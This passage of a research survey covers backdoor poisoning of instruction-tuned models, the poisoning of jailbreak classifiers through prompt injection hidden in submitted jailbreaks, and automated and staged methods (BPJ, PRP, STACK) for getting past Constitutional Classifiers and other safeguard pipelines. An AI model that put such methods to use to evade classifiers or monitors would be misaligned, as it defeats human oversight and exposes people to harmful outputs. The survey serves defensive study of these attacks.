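PoisonedAlign leaves tests against injection-specific defenses to later work, so it shows that poison can weaken a model's ordinary resistance, but not whether it defeats StruQ or SecAlign. There is reason to doubt that it would, because SecAlign trains on inputs of the same form with the opposite preference. Applying SecAlign after PoisonedAlign would therefore train directly against the planted tendency. A backdoor that activates only on a trigger avoids this conflict.

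### Later training that does remove backdoors

Other experiments have removed backdoors with further training, sometimes surprisingly little. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger that made models switch from English to German. They used the switch as a stand-in for harmful behavior because it is easy to measure. To imitate safety training, they then trained the models to answer in English even when the user wrote in German.

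On Pythia-6.9B, an open model, 2,000 such samples reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. On GPT-3.5-turbo, which had been poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, about 100 were enough to bring the rate below 30%, although some of the backdoor remained.

Clean training unrelated to the planted behavior also worked in one case, but it took far more data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, then continued training on harmless samples. After about 100,000 samples, the attack success rate was close to zero. When they continued Pythia's original pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier training.

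Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, took a different approach, which they call defensive poisoning. The developer suspects that a dataset is poisoned but doesn't know the trigger. While training on it, the developer plants several harmless backdoors that make the model produce strings of nonsense, and afterwards trains the model to respond normally to those known triggers. The second stage minimizes

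L = CE(x, y) − λ log σ( π_θ(y | x_d) / π_θ(y_d | x_d) )

CE(x, y) is the usual loss for giving the clean answer y to a clean request x. The second term compares the probabilities of the clean answer and the nonsense y_d when the request contains the developer's own trigger (x_d). Minimizing the loss favors the clean answer over y_d, and λ sets this term's weight.

The method relies on the model processing both sets of triggers in partly the same way, so that breaking the developer's backdoors also breaks the attacker's. Kim and Lee found some evidence for this. The attacker's trigger sometimes produced the developer's nonsense, and the developer's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behavior. The two sets of triggers also caused changes inside the model that overlapped far more than expected by chance.

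Researchers poisoned 20% of a 52,000-sample dataset to make models abusive or unhelpful, trying four kinds of trigger. On Llama2-7B, the triggers produced abusive replies 84% to 96% of the time. Plain retraining on 128 clean samples almost eliminated one backdoor but left the other three working 80% to 95% of the time. Defensive poisoning with the same 128 samples cut the success rate of all four to 1% or less.

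The defense did not always work this well. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, produced abusive replies less than 1% of the time with four defensive triggers, but between 39% and 97% of the time with six, depending on the attacker's trigger. Kim and Lee think that too many planted triggers taught the model to react to anything unusual. The defense also reduced the share of normal requests that Qwen3-8B handled correctly, from 90% with clean training to between 77% and 89%.

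### Why some backdoors survive and others do not

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but putting them side by side narrows the possibilities.

| Planted behavior | Later training | What that training touched | Backdoor's success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey marked injections (Chen and colleagues) | SecAlign, about 20,000 samples | Injections without the trigger | About 98% on phishing |
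| Switch to German, Pythia (Souly and colleagues) | 2,000 German questions answered in English | The planted output itself | Near 0% |
| Comply with harmful requests, Llama 3.1 (Souly and colleagues) | About 100,000 harmless samples | Neither trigger nor behavior | Near 0% |
| Abusive replies, Llama2-7B (Kim and Lee) | 128 clean samples | Neither trigger nor behavior | 2% to 95% |
| Abusive replies, Llama2-7B (Kim and Lee) | Defensive poisoning, then 128 clean samples | Substitute triggers | 0% to 1% |

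Whether training touches the planted behavior seems to matter a great deal, but how it does so matters too. SecAlign trains against obeying injected instructions, much as the simulated safety training worked against answering in German. But German is a recognizable kind of output, so a model can be trained to avoid it altogether, which suppresses the backdoor's effect whether or not the trigger is present. The answer to an injected instruction is ordinary text, and the model must still be able to produce it when a legitimate user asks for the same thing. SecAlign can therefore only teach the model when to give that answer, which leaves room for a hidden exception.

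The harmful-request experiment by Souly and colleagues shows how easily a model learns such an exception. For every poisoned sample, they included another in which the model refused a harmful request that lacked the trigger. One Llama model trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, refused every harmful request without the trigger and complied with 96% of those with it. The refusals taught the model to limit the exception to requests with the trigger, but did not prevent it from learning the exception.

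Defensive poisoning worked without the attacker's trigger, so later training evidently doesn't have to include the trigger to counter a backdoor. This refines the explanation for SecAlign's failure. Later training has to change whatever internal mechanism the trigger activates, and including the trigger is only the most obvious way to do that. These experiments didn't test defensive poisoning against a backdoor that makes the model follow injected instructions, so for the email company it is still only a promising idea.

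The number of poisoned samples probably also explains part of the difference. The GPT-3.5 backdoors came from 90 or 180 samples. Yulin Chen's team used 2,000 in their main experiments, and when they used only 100, StruQ removed most of the effect. But Kim and Lee used roughly 10,000 and still removed their backdoors, so using many samples doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive.

Model size explains little within this group, because Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, lost its backdoor while models of nearly the same size kept theirs. Size may matter at larger scales. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic in which backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Souly's team also suggests that GPT-3.5's backdoor was easy to remove because OpenAI's service probably adjusts only a small number of weights,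 though the company hasn't published how the service works.

### Whether screening the data closes the route

Removing poisoned samples before training would avoid having to clean up afterwards. Yulin Chen's team tested two filters based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. One filter discards the most improbable samples, but on average the poisoned samples were less improbable than the clean ones. The other looks for words whose removal makes a text much more probable, but removing the trigger changed the probability too little to expose it.

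A screen for harmful content would find little, because the instructions in the poisoned samples were harmless. Checking the structure of the samples might work better. In both the backdoor and PoisonedAlign, a poisoned sample contains two competing instructions and trains the model to answer the wrong one, which a careful reader or a specialized detector could notice. Shao and colleagues propose using an existing injection detector to find such samples, and they expect attackers to respond with subtler ones.

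A filter also has to catch a very large share of the poison. If an attacker plants 2,000 samples and the filter removes 90%, 200 remain, which is between the 100 samples whose effect StruQ mostly removed and the 500 that worked as well as the full dose. An attacker who expects filtering can plant more samples, but this gives the developer more chances to notice a pattern and discard the whole dataset.

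A large dataset offers less protection against poisoning than one might expect. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. One hundred documents were not enough for any model size. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) that taught models chosen responses to particular prompts without including those examples in the training text, so searching the text for the examples could not reveal the attack.

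All of this assumes that the attacker can get samples into the training data. If the email company writes its own instruction data, or starts from a model that a large laboratory has already instruction-tuned, an attacker who poisons a public instruction dataset may never affect its model. Sizhe Chen and colleagues recommend starting from such a model because it gives SecAlign better results. The company then depends on the laboratory's data checks, which it usually can't inspect.

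If an attacker does poison a large laboratory's data, the model will then go through much more training than the models in these experiments did. Because of limited resources, Yulin Chen and colleagues tested only models of about 8 billion parameters, with a single round of defensive training after the poisoning. Souly and colleagues say they have not shown an attack that persists through realistic post-training, the full sequence of instruction and safety training that a commercial model receives.

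## Experiments: prompt injection that corrupts a jailbreak classifier

An attacker who poisons a public dataset has to hope that some developer will train on it. Attackers have a more direct way to reach the training data of developers who keep retraining their content classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks, because these developers seek out text that attackers wrote and build training data from it.

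### How Rapid Response works

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observe that people have publicly broken even strong jailbreak defenses within hours of release. They therefore propose accepting that some jailbreaks will get through and blocking each new kind soon after it appears.

The developer first has to notice the jailbreak, for instance by checking the model's answers afterwards with a method too slow to run while the user waits. Next, a language model reads the jailbreak and writes many variants that use the same technique to ask for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation. The developer then retrains the classifier on the variants, labeled unsafe, and ordinary requests, labeled safe.

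The experiments tested this on six kinds of jailbreak, using Llama Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta, to protect three models. After seeing one example of each kind, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions. Much of the benefit came from training on variants of the examples. Across both sets of attacks, retraining on the examples alone left an average success rate of 12%, while asking for 1,000 variants of each kind lowered it to about 1.3%.

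Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists proliferation, or training on variants of known jailbreaks, among the company's responses to new jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, which at the time blocked help with biological weapons. The company tested the method on about 16,000 red-team prompts, split by date. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), training on variants of the earlier prompts cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though putting it into service could take days. The training also raised the rate of false alarms on some material, such as a set of advanced biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5% on that set.

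Anthropic finds jailbreaks by monitoring its own traffic, hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets, and paying $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of jailbreaks that work across many questions. All three bring in text from people trying to beat the classifier. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who learned how a rapid response system worked might design attacks to exploit it.

### From a submitted jailbreak to a poisoned classifier

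Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, built an attack of this kind. It combines three attack classes:

1. Prompt injection: the attacker hides instructions inside a working jailbreak and lets the developer collect it. The model that writes variants follows the hidden instructions and produces text of the attacker's choosing.
2. Data poisoning: the developer labels this text unsafe, like everything else that model writes, and trains the classifier on it.
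3. Jailbreak: the attacker later sends a harmful request in a form that the retrained classifier lets through.

The attacker in this threat model can't change the harmless training samples or any labels. The submission must also remain a real jailbreak, or the developer would discard it. Huang and colleagues designed the hidden instructions to stay inactive when the developer checks the submission. A language model judge rated 97% of their submissions harmful, compared with 90% of ordinary jailbreaks. It found that about 88% of their submissions kept the original harmful goal, compared with 89% of ordinary jailbreaks.

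The poisoning disables the defense by making the classifier miss the later jailbreak. The injection is mainly a way to get poisoned samples into the training set. When Huang and colleagues skipped the injection and placed the samples there directly, the classifier still acquired a backdoor. But an outsider can't normally write to a company's training set, whereas anyone can send the company a jailbreak.

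The attack needs few submissions. The training set in the main experiments had N = 6,000 samples. Half were harmless requests from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The other half were variants of three kinds of jailbreak, with 300 collected examples and 1,000 variants of each kind. Each collected example therefore produced α = 1,000/300 ≈ 3.33 training samples on average. To poison a share p of the training set, an attacker needs to submit

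r = ⌈pN/α⌉

jailbreaks, where the brackets mean rounding up. For p = 1%, that is 60 poisoned samples from r = 18 submissions, or 2% of the 900 collected jailbreaks. The true share was somewhat lower because the injection didn't always work.

Huang and colleagues write that one crafted input can expand into hundreds of poisoned samples, but in their own experiments each input produced three or four. The number depends on how many examples the developer has. In the fastest setting that Peng and colleagues tested, the developer sees one example of each kind of jailbreak and asks for 1,000 variants of it. An attacker who supplied that example could in principle corrupt all 1,000, but this is an extrapolation from the two set-ups that neither team tested.

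### False alarms on chosen topics

The simpler use of the attack makes the classifier block harmless requests. The attacker gets the variant-writing model to produce harmless text that shares some feature, such as a subject or a format. Because the developer labels all of this text unsafe, the classifier learns to treat the feature as a sign that text is unsafe.

The table shows results with 1% of the training set poisoned. The classifier was Llama Guard 4, a later version with 12 billion parameters.

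| Target of the poison | False alarms on the target | False alarms elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0% to 23% in other formats |
| Questions in plain text | 91% | 0% to 2% in other formats |
| Five school and university subjects | 47% to 98%, average 78% | 4.7% on average in other subjects |
| The name of one chatbot | 95% | Below 12% for two rival chatbots |

The same classifier retrained on clean data raised almost no false alarms on the formats or subjects. Professional law was the most affected subject, at 98%, and high school biology was the least affected. Poison aimed at econometrics also affected related subjects such as machine learning.

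The attack also caused false alarms on ordinary requests in general. Copying random harmless requests was much less effective at poisoning rates of 5% or less, so the team chose examples that covered as many common phrases as possible. Huang and colleagues then report false-alarm rates of up to 88% with 1% of the training set poisoned. They also report rates of 39% to 50% across four varied collections with 5% poisoned, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figure at 1%. Both results are far above the 0.8% to 3.2% after clean training.

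These results depended heavily on the injection. When the team added a chatbot's name to the submitted jailbreaks without any hidden instructions, the classifier flagged only 6% to 9.5% of harmless requests naming that chatbot.

An attacker might cause false alarms so that a service blocks any mention of a competitor's product or becomes useless for one profession. False alarms on such narrow targets are harder to notice. Anthropic's check on advanced biology questions would probably reveal poison aimed at biology, but not poison aimed at a company's name. Broad false alarms are easier to spot, but Huang and colleagues point out that these could push a developer to loosen the classifier, which would let more jailbreaks through. They didn't measure how often that would happen.

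### Missed harmful requests

Making the classifier miss harmful requests is harder, because the attacker can't label anything safe. Huang and colleagues found an indirect method they call the Omission Attack. The attacker picks a concept, takes harmless requests that mention it, removes the mentions, and uses the injection to add the edited requests to the training set, labeled unsafe. Afterwards, adding the concept to a harmful request makes the classifier much more likely to label it safe. The concept works as a backdoor trigger even though it never appears in the poisoned samples.

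The experiments tested three concepts on 100 plainly stated harmful requests and 150 jailbreaks of each of three kinds, again with a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Concept, and how the attacker later refers to it | Plain harmful requests missed | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| A type of creative AI tool, in the original wording | 91% and 96% in two runs | 74% of one kind |
| The same, in related wording absent from training | 89% and 98% in two runs | 18% to 66%, by kind |
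| A human-like writing style, in a short phrase | 73% | 0% to 66%, by kind |
| The same, in a longer paraphrase | 98% | 41% to 67%, by kind |
| A well-known series of novels | 87% | 55% of one kind |

The jailbreak figures in the first two rows come from the runs with the lower rates for plain requests.

For the novels, a classifier trained on clean data missed 6% of the plain requests and none of the jailbreaks when both contained the same references. So the references alone did little to disguise the requests.

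The team trained each classifier until it recognized at least 90% of the jailbreaks of each kind in a held-out validation set. As with other backdoors, a developer who ran this check without knowing the concept would see only that the classifier had learned to block the new attacks.

The highest miss rates are less alarming than they look because they are for plain harmful requests, which a model's refusal training should stop even if the classifier doesn't. An attacker who wants an answer usually needs a jailbreak, and the poisoned classifiers missed fewer of those. Huang and colleagues also tested the classifier alone, so their results don't show how often a full safeguard pipeline would give a harmful answer. For example, adding a theme from a novel to a jailbreak might make it less effective against the main model.

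Even so, missing 41% to 67% of jailbreaks is a serious failure for a classifier just trained on the same kinds of jailbreak. The attack may also have been weaker because it relied on prompt injection. When the team put the samples for the first concept directly in the training set, the classifier missed 94% to 100% of jailbreaks that contained the concept, but only 62% or 63% of plain requests.

### Why an omitted concept comes to signal safety

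Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to the contrast between the two halves of the training set. The poisoned samples closely resemble the harmless requests in the other half, and differ from some of them mainly in lacking the concept. A classifier can't separate the two groups by looking for harm, because neither contains any.

Suppose, for illustration, that the training set has 50 harmless requests that mention the concept, labeled safe, and 50 similar harmless requests with the mention removed, labeled unsafe. A rule that looks for harm gets only the first 50 right, while the rule "safe only if the concept is present" gets all 100 right. The classifier may therefore learn the second rule and apply it to requests that really are harmful.

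This explanation fits the AI tool better than the novels. At most three of the harmless conversations in the training set mentioned the novels, so the classifier had very few pairs to compare. Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier also relies on its original training, in which the novels would have appeared mostly in harmless text. That is plausible, but a classifier retrained on clean data had the same original training and missed only 6% of plain requests. The poisoned samples must therefore contribute to the effect, but the experiments don't establish exactly how.

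There is better evidence that the classifier learns a concept and not just a string of words. Wording that never appeared in training worked about as well as the original wording. With the novels, scattering characters' names through a jailbreak got it past the poisoned classifier only 15% of the time, compared with 55% when a language model rewrote the jailbreak around the theme. A developer who found and blocked one trigger phrase would probably leave many others working.

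The team also looked inside a poisoned classifier. At each layer, they took the average internal state for unsafe prompts, subtracted the average for safe ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction r̂, and the score of a prompt x with internal state h(x) is

s(x) = h(x) · r̂

A positive score means that the classifier represents the prompt as unsafe. Adding the concept to harmful prompts made no visible difference to their scores in the early and middle layers. From about layer 30 onwards, it lowered their scores sharply towards those of harmless prompts, while random text of the same length had almost no effect. The backdoor evidently changes how the classifier represents the request, and not only the final step that turns the representation into a verdict. The measurement locates this change but does not explain why the omission causes it.

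### Filtering submissions and hardening the model that reads them

Both uses of the attack depend on the variant-writing model obeying hidden instructions, so the team tested two defenses against prompt injection.

The first was a filter modeled on PromptArmor. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model to check whether a text contains injected instructions and to identify any it finds, so that a program can delete them. The paper tests this method on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which software agents handle banking, travel and office work. With each of three recent models as the checker, the method missed fewer than 1% of injections and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean texts. When a program searched for injections that would beat the filter, the filter missed 2.3% of them, and only 0.3% of the attacks succeeded.

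The filter did worse on submitted jailbreaks. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions overall and 24.1% of those aimed at coding requests, and it wrongly flagged 3.8% of the ordinary jailbreaks. The choice of checker may explain part of the gap, because Huang and colleagues used a small, inexpensive model, and Shi and colleagues found that weaker checkers miss far more injections. Injected instructions are also harder to spot in jailbreaks. A command stands out in a list of bank transactions, but every submitted jailbreak is already a manipulative text full of instructions.

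The filter was poor at removing the injections. Of the poisoned submissions it caught, it deleted the whole text of 35% and left traces of the injection in 56%. A developer could instead discard everything the filter flags, but would lose a few genuine jailbreaks. Because the filter misses 10.3% of poisoned submissions, an attacker would then have to send about 175 to get 18 through. Those 175 would equal more than half of the 300 jailbreaks of one kind in the experiment, and a developer might well notice so many.

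Another option is to check the variants before training on them. The poisoned samples are harmless requests labeled as jailbreaks, so a second model might flag them as mislabeled. Huang and colleagues mention such filters but didn't test one. They worry that it is hard to define what a harmful variant should look like without throwing out useful variety. Jailbreaks often work by looking harmless, so a strict filter could discard the disguised examples that are most important for training the classifier.

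The second defense tested replaced the variant-writing model with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with SecAlign to resist prompt injection. Meta SecAlign did not follow the hidden instructions, and the false alarm rate on professional law fell from 98% to 0%.

This result is striking, but it covers only one subject and one of the two uses of the attack. Huang and colleagues didn't test Meta SecAlign against the Omission Attack, and their hidden instructions were fixed, handwritten templates that they hadn't adapted to the new model. They cite several papers that describe successful attacks on Meta SecAlign and similar defenses. They expect automated methods to find injections that hijack any variant-writing model, but in their own experiment the defense worked.

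### Whether fast adaptation has to leave the classifier open to poison

Huang and colleagues argue more broadly that a rapid response system can't combine fast adaptation to new attacks, strong generalization and resistance to poisoned data, and that current designs give up resistance to poisoning.

The experiments support parts of this. A classifier that adapts quickly learns from few examples, so each submission has more influence. The same generalization that lets it recognize a new jailbreak also lets a backdoor respond to wording that never appeared in training. A developer who waits for more examples, or has people read every submission, gains some protection but adapts more slowly.

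The experiments don't show that the conflict is unavoidable. Changing the variant-writing model blocked the attack on professional law without making the developer wait for more examples. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Huang and colleagues concluded from this result that the vulnerability "is not inevitable across all adaptive guard training pipelines." The later version drops that sentence and keeps the stronger claim. The earlier wording fits the evidence better, since the team has shown that one design is vulnerable and that one change to it stopped one attack.

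It is also uncertain how far the results apply to a company's live system. The team rebuilt the method from published descriptions rather than attacking Anthropic's pipeline. They used an open classifier, and had Google's Gemini models write the variants because GPT and Claude models refused. A real developer may mix new variants into a much larger training set, have staff examine reported jailbreaks, or run tests that the reconstruction lacked. The effect also depends on the classifier. With a much smaller one of 86 million parameters, tested in the workshop version, the attack through the pipeline had a noticeable effect on only one kind of jailbreak.

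On the other hand, the team's attacker was fairly weak. It used fixed templates and supplied only 18 of the collected jailbreaks, or 2%. A company that pays for jailbreaks or gathers them from public forums can't easily rule out that an attacker contributed that many.

Huang and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say they notified those they thought might be directly affected and received approval before publishing. They don't name the people they notified or describe any changes made in response.

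The success of Meta SecAlign suggests a longer chain of attacks, although this is an inference and the full chain appears to be untested. The training that stopped the injection is the same kind that Yulin Chen's team defeated with a backdoor planted in a model's earlier instruction data. An attacker who had poisoned the variant-writing model in that way could put the trigger in a submitted jailbreak, regain control of the variants and corrupt the classifier. This may not work easily, because Yulin Chen's team used models roughly a tenth the size of Meta SecAlign, and the attacker would need to get poisoned samples into the training data of the model that the developer later chose to write its variants.

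## Experiments: jailbreaks, staged attacks and fine-tuning against content classifiers

Huang and colleagues beat a classifier by corrupting its training data. An attacker can also leave the classifier unchanged and look for harmful text that it fails to detect. Early tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers showed that finding such text by hand is slow when the classifier is good.

### How the first Constitutional Classifiers held up

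*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers placed around a language model. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and used language models to generate the classifiers' training examples from it.

To test an early version, the team invited 405 people to join a bug-bounty program and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts (the team's average estimate is 4,720), nobody submitted a method that answered all ten in even half the detail an unprotected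 model would give.

Some harmful information did get through. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the most anyone got answered was six of the ten questions. One submission seemed to get all ten answered, until the team found an error in the software around the classifier. It let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. The error was an accident, but it shows how a flaw at one entry point can undo a defense at another.

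The early version also refused too many harmless requests to be used commercially. A later one raised refusals on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. With these classifiers, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without them. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a further test of one version spent about 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak.

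### The system that replaced them

Anthropic has since redesigned the classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the old design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless text, so that the prompt classifier missed it. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt, which the answer classifier did not see.

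Both tricks made the model less useful. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% in one attack and to 32% in another. Cunningham and colleagues still considered the tricks a serious concern, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find versions that reduced accuracy less.

The new design has one classifier read the prompt and the answer together. That worked better but cost more, so the team put a cheap check in front of it. A probe is a simple formula that reads the guarded model's internal activity as it writes. In its basic form, the score is

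z = w · h + b

where h is a list of numbers describing the model's internal state, and training sets w and b. The model computes h anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. When the probe's score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

The table compares four designs. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

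| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

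Compute use clearly fell, but the gain in security is less certain because the last row is based on a single jailbreak. If the newest design were as weak as the oldest and discoveries were independent, red teamers making 198,000 attempts would still find at most one jailbreak about 12% of the time. The designs also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and the payment rules partway through. Experts working outside the bounty program, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the third design.

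On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Adding the probe to a classifier also improved security more than adding a second classifier did. Yang saw something similar when pairing fixed rules with a language model.

In June 2026, Anthropic added another layer, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5, this catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1%. Because the same model writes the answer and judges it, an attack that corrupts the model could in principle damage both the answer and the assessment.

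In July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique behind recent US export controls in over 99% of cases. That figure covers a known technique and is only weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. A classifier also has to be running to block anything, and in August, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported a gap in coverage that had lasted 11 months.

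### Jailbreaks aimed at the classifier

An ordinary jailbreak gets the main model to answer, but a classifier that reads the answer can still block it. *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can also attack the classifier through the main model. The attack finds text that makes the classifier misjudge whatever follows it, and gets the main model to include that text in its answer.

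One well-known automated jailbreak succeeded on 90% of harmful requests against Vicuna-33B, an open model. Adding either of two guard models cut the success rate to about 15%, and PRP raised it to between 55% and 73%. PRP also succeeded 80% of the time against a Llama 2 model guarded by GPT-3.5, although the attackers had not tuned the attack on either model. These guards were general-purpose chat models instructed to look for harm, which are far weaker than a classifier trained for the job.

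Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) works against the stronger kind of classifier. Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, built an automated search for text that stops a classifier from flagging a harmful request. Each query reveals only whether the classifier flagged it. Against a strong classifier, nearly every attempt fails, so small improvements are hard to detect. BPJ solves this by measuring progress on easier versions of the task and gradually making them harder.

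| | Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prompt classifier on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries needed | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score of the harmful answers | 26%, or 68% with extra prompting | 76% |
| Best score within 50 queries per question | 40%, or 80% with extra prompting | 94% |

The scores measure the share of expected technical details in the answers to biological questions that the search had not used. Without the attack, both systems scored 0%. The averages exclude attempts that produced no answer, so they overstate what an attacker gets from a typical attempt.

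Anthropic confirmed that BPJ would have met its bounty program's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded with so little access. The attack's low price does not include several months of research. Davies and colleagues withheld some details and checked that experienced engineers could not easily rebuild the attack from the paper.

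BPJ gets past only the classifier. To get past the model's own refusals, the team added a simple jailbreak that people had already found. The complete attack therefore combines two attacks of the same class, both in the user's prompt.

The BPJ paper recommends monitoring batches of queries, in addition to checking single conversations, because the attack needs so many queries. Each query may look like one more failed jailbreak, but hundreds of thousands of related failures form a pattern that can lead to a ban. The paper's tests ran BPJ on accounts exempt from bans. An attacker using ordinary accounts would have to spread the queries across many of them. With 1,000 accounts, for example, the attack on Anthropic's system would need 660 queries from each, and a monitor would have to connect the accounts to see the whole search.

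### What a jailbreak costs the model

A model that has to decode a disguised request or play an elaborate role often gives worse answers, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. This has also reassured developers, because if the loss is large, an attacker who gets past the classifier still gets poor answers.

In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax for 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. They calculated it as

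tax = (A₀ − A_J) / A₀

where A₀ is the model's accuracy without a jailbreak and A_J its accuracy with one. They tried ten ways of prompting the jailbroken model and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

The average tax was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning. Much of the difference came from disguised text, which the larger models were better at decoding. The tax tended to be higher for jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt, and it was higher on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on recall questions.

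BPJ reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. The text it adds seems to affect the classifier but leave the question unchanged, so the main model can ignore it. On three protected Claude models, BPJ got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest classifier, which by then evaluated prompts and answers together. Some complicated ciphers also evaded it fairly often, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. BPJ texts that evaded the classifier more thoroughly did not reduce the model's accuracy more.

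Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases should not assume that jailbreaks make a model much less capable. That seems right for answering questions, but it may be too pessimistic for longer tasks. In a preliminary test on one agentic task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect substitute for the long, detailed answers that an attacker would want.

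### Breaking a pipeline one component at a time

BPJ's designers already had a jailbreak for the main model. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, asked how an attacker could break a whole safeguard pipeline. Theirs had a prompt classifier f_q, a main model m and an answer classifier f_r. For a query q, the user receives the answer m(q) only if

f_q(q) < t_q and f_r(m(q)) < t_r

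where t_q and t_r are the scores at which the classifiers block. Otherwise the user gets a refusal.

The main model was Qwen3-14B, and a smaller open model, Gemma 2, acted as both classifiers. The team set the thresholds strictly enough to refuse 15% of harmless queries, far more than most services could accept. On a set of clearly dangerous requests, the best ordinary jailbreak, which rephrases a request persuasively up to 40 times, succeeded on 0%. STACK, which finds a separate piece of text to defeat each component and combines the pieces in one prompt, succeeded on 71%.

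STACK relies on knowing which component blocked each failed attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate text in a thousand gets past each of the three components, independently of the others. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed has to get all three pieces right at once, which takes about a billion random guesses. If the attacker also knows where each attempt stopped, they can solve the components one at a time, keeping each piece that works, and need only about 3,000 guesses. Real searches are more efficient than random guessing, but the feedback helps them in the same way.

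McKenzie and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4's API showed which component had blocked a query, and that an attacker could infer this for GPT-5 from indirect signs. They found vulnerabilities in both systems by attacking the components separately.

They also tested an attacker without this feedback, who develops the classifier attacks on a stand-in pipeline and then uses them on the real one. This succeeded 33% of the time and took 15 hours of computing on a high-end chip, compared with 507 for the full attack. It needed only 40 queries to the target per request, so monitoring across queries would be less likely to catch it. The 33% somewhat overstates what such an attacker could achieve, because the team saved time by using direct access to the target's components to choose the best texts. The attack would also fail against a classifier that checks an answer as the model writes it, as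 Anthropic's do.

The pieces of a staged attack interfere with each other. Text that fools a classifier can distract the main model, which then gives a vaguer answer or goes off topic. With the classifiers switched off, the complete STACK prompt did worse than the persuasive rephrasing alone. McKenzie and colleagues think a search that optimized the pieces together would reduce the interference. The 71% figure comes from the best of four complete attacks.

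They recommend several fixes:

- Make every refusal look the same, for instance by having the main model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a query.
- Run each query through every stage even after one has flagged it, so that the response time gives nothing away.
- Keep the classifiers and close relatives of them private, and train them on data outsiders don't have, so that a stand-in is a poor guide.

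The second fix would be expensive for Cunningham and colleagues' design, which saves money by sending few exchanges to the second stage. Hiding which component refused would not always stop BPJ, because an attacker who already has a jailbreak that reliably works on the main model can assume that any refusal comes from a classifier.

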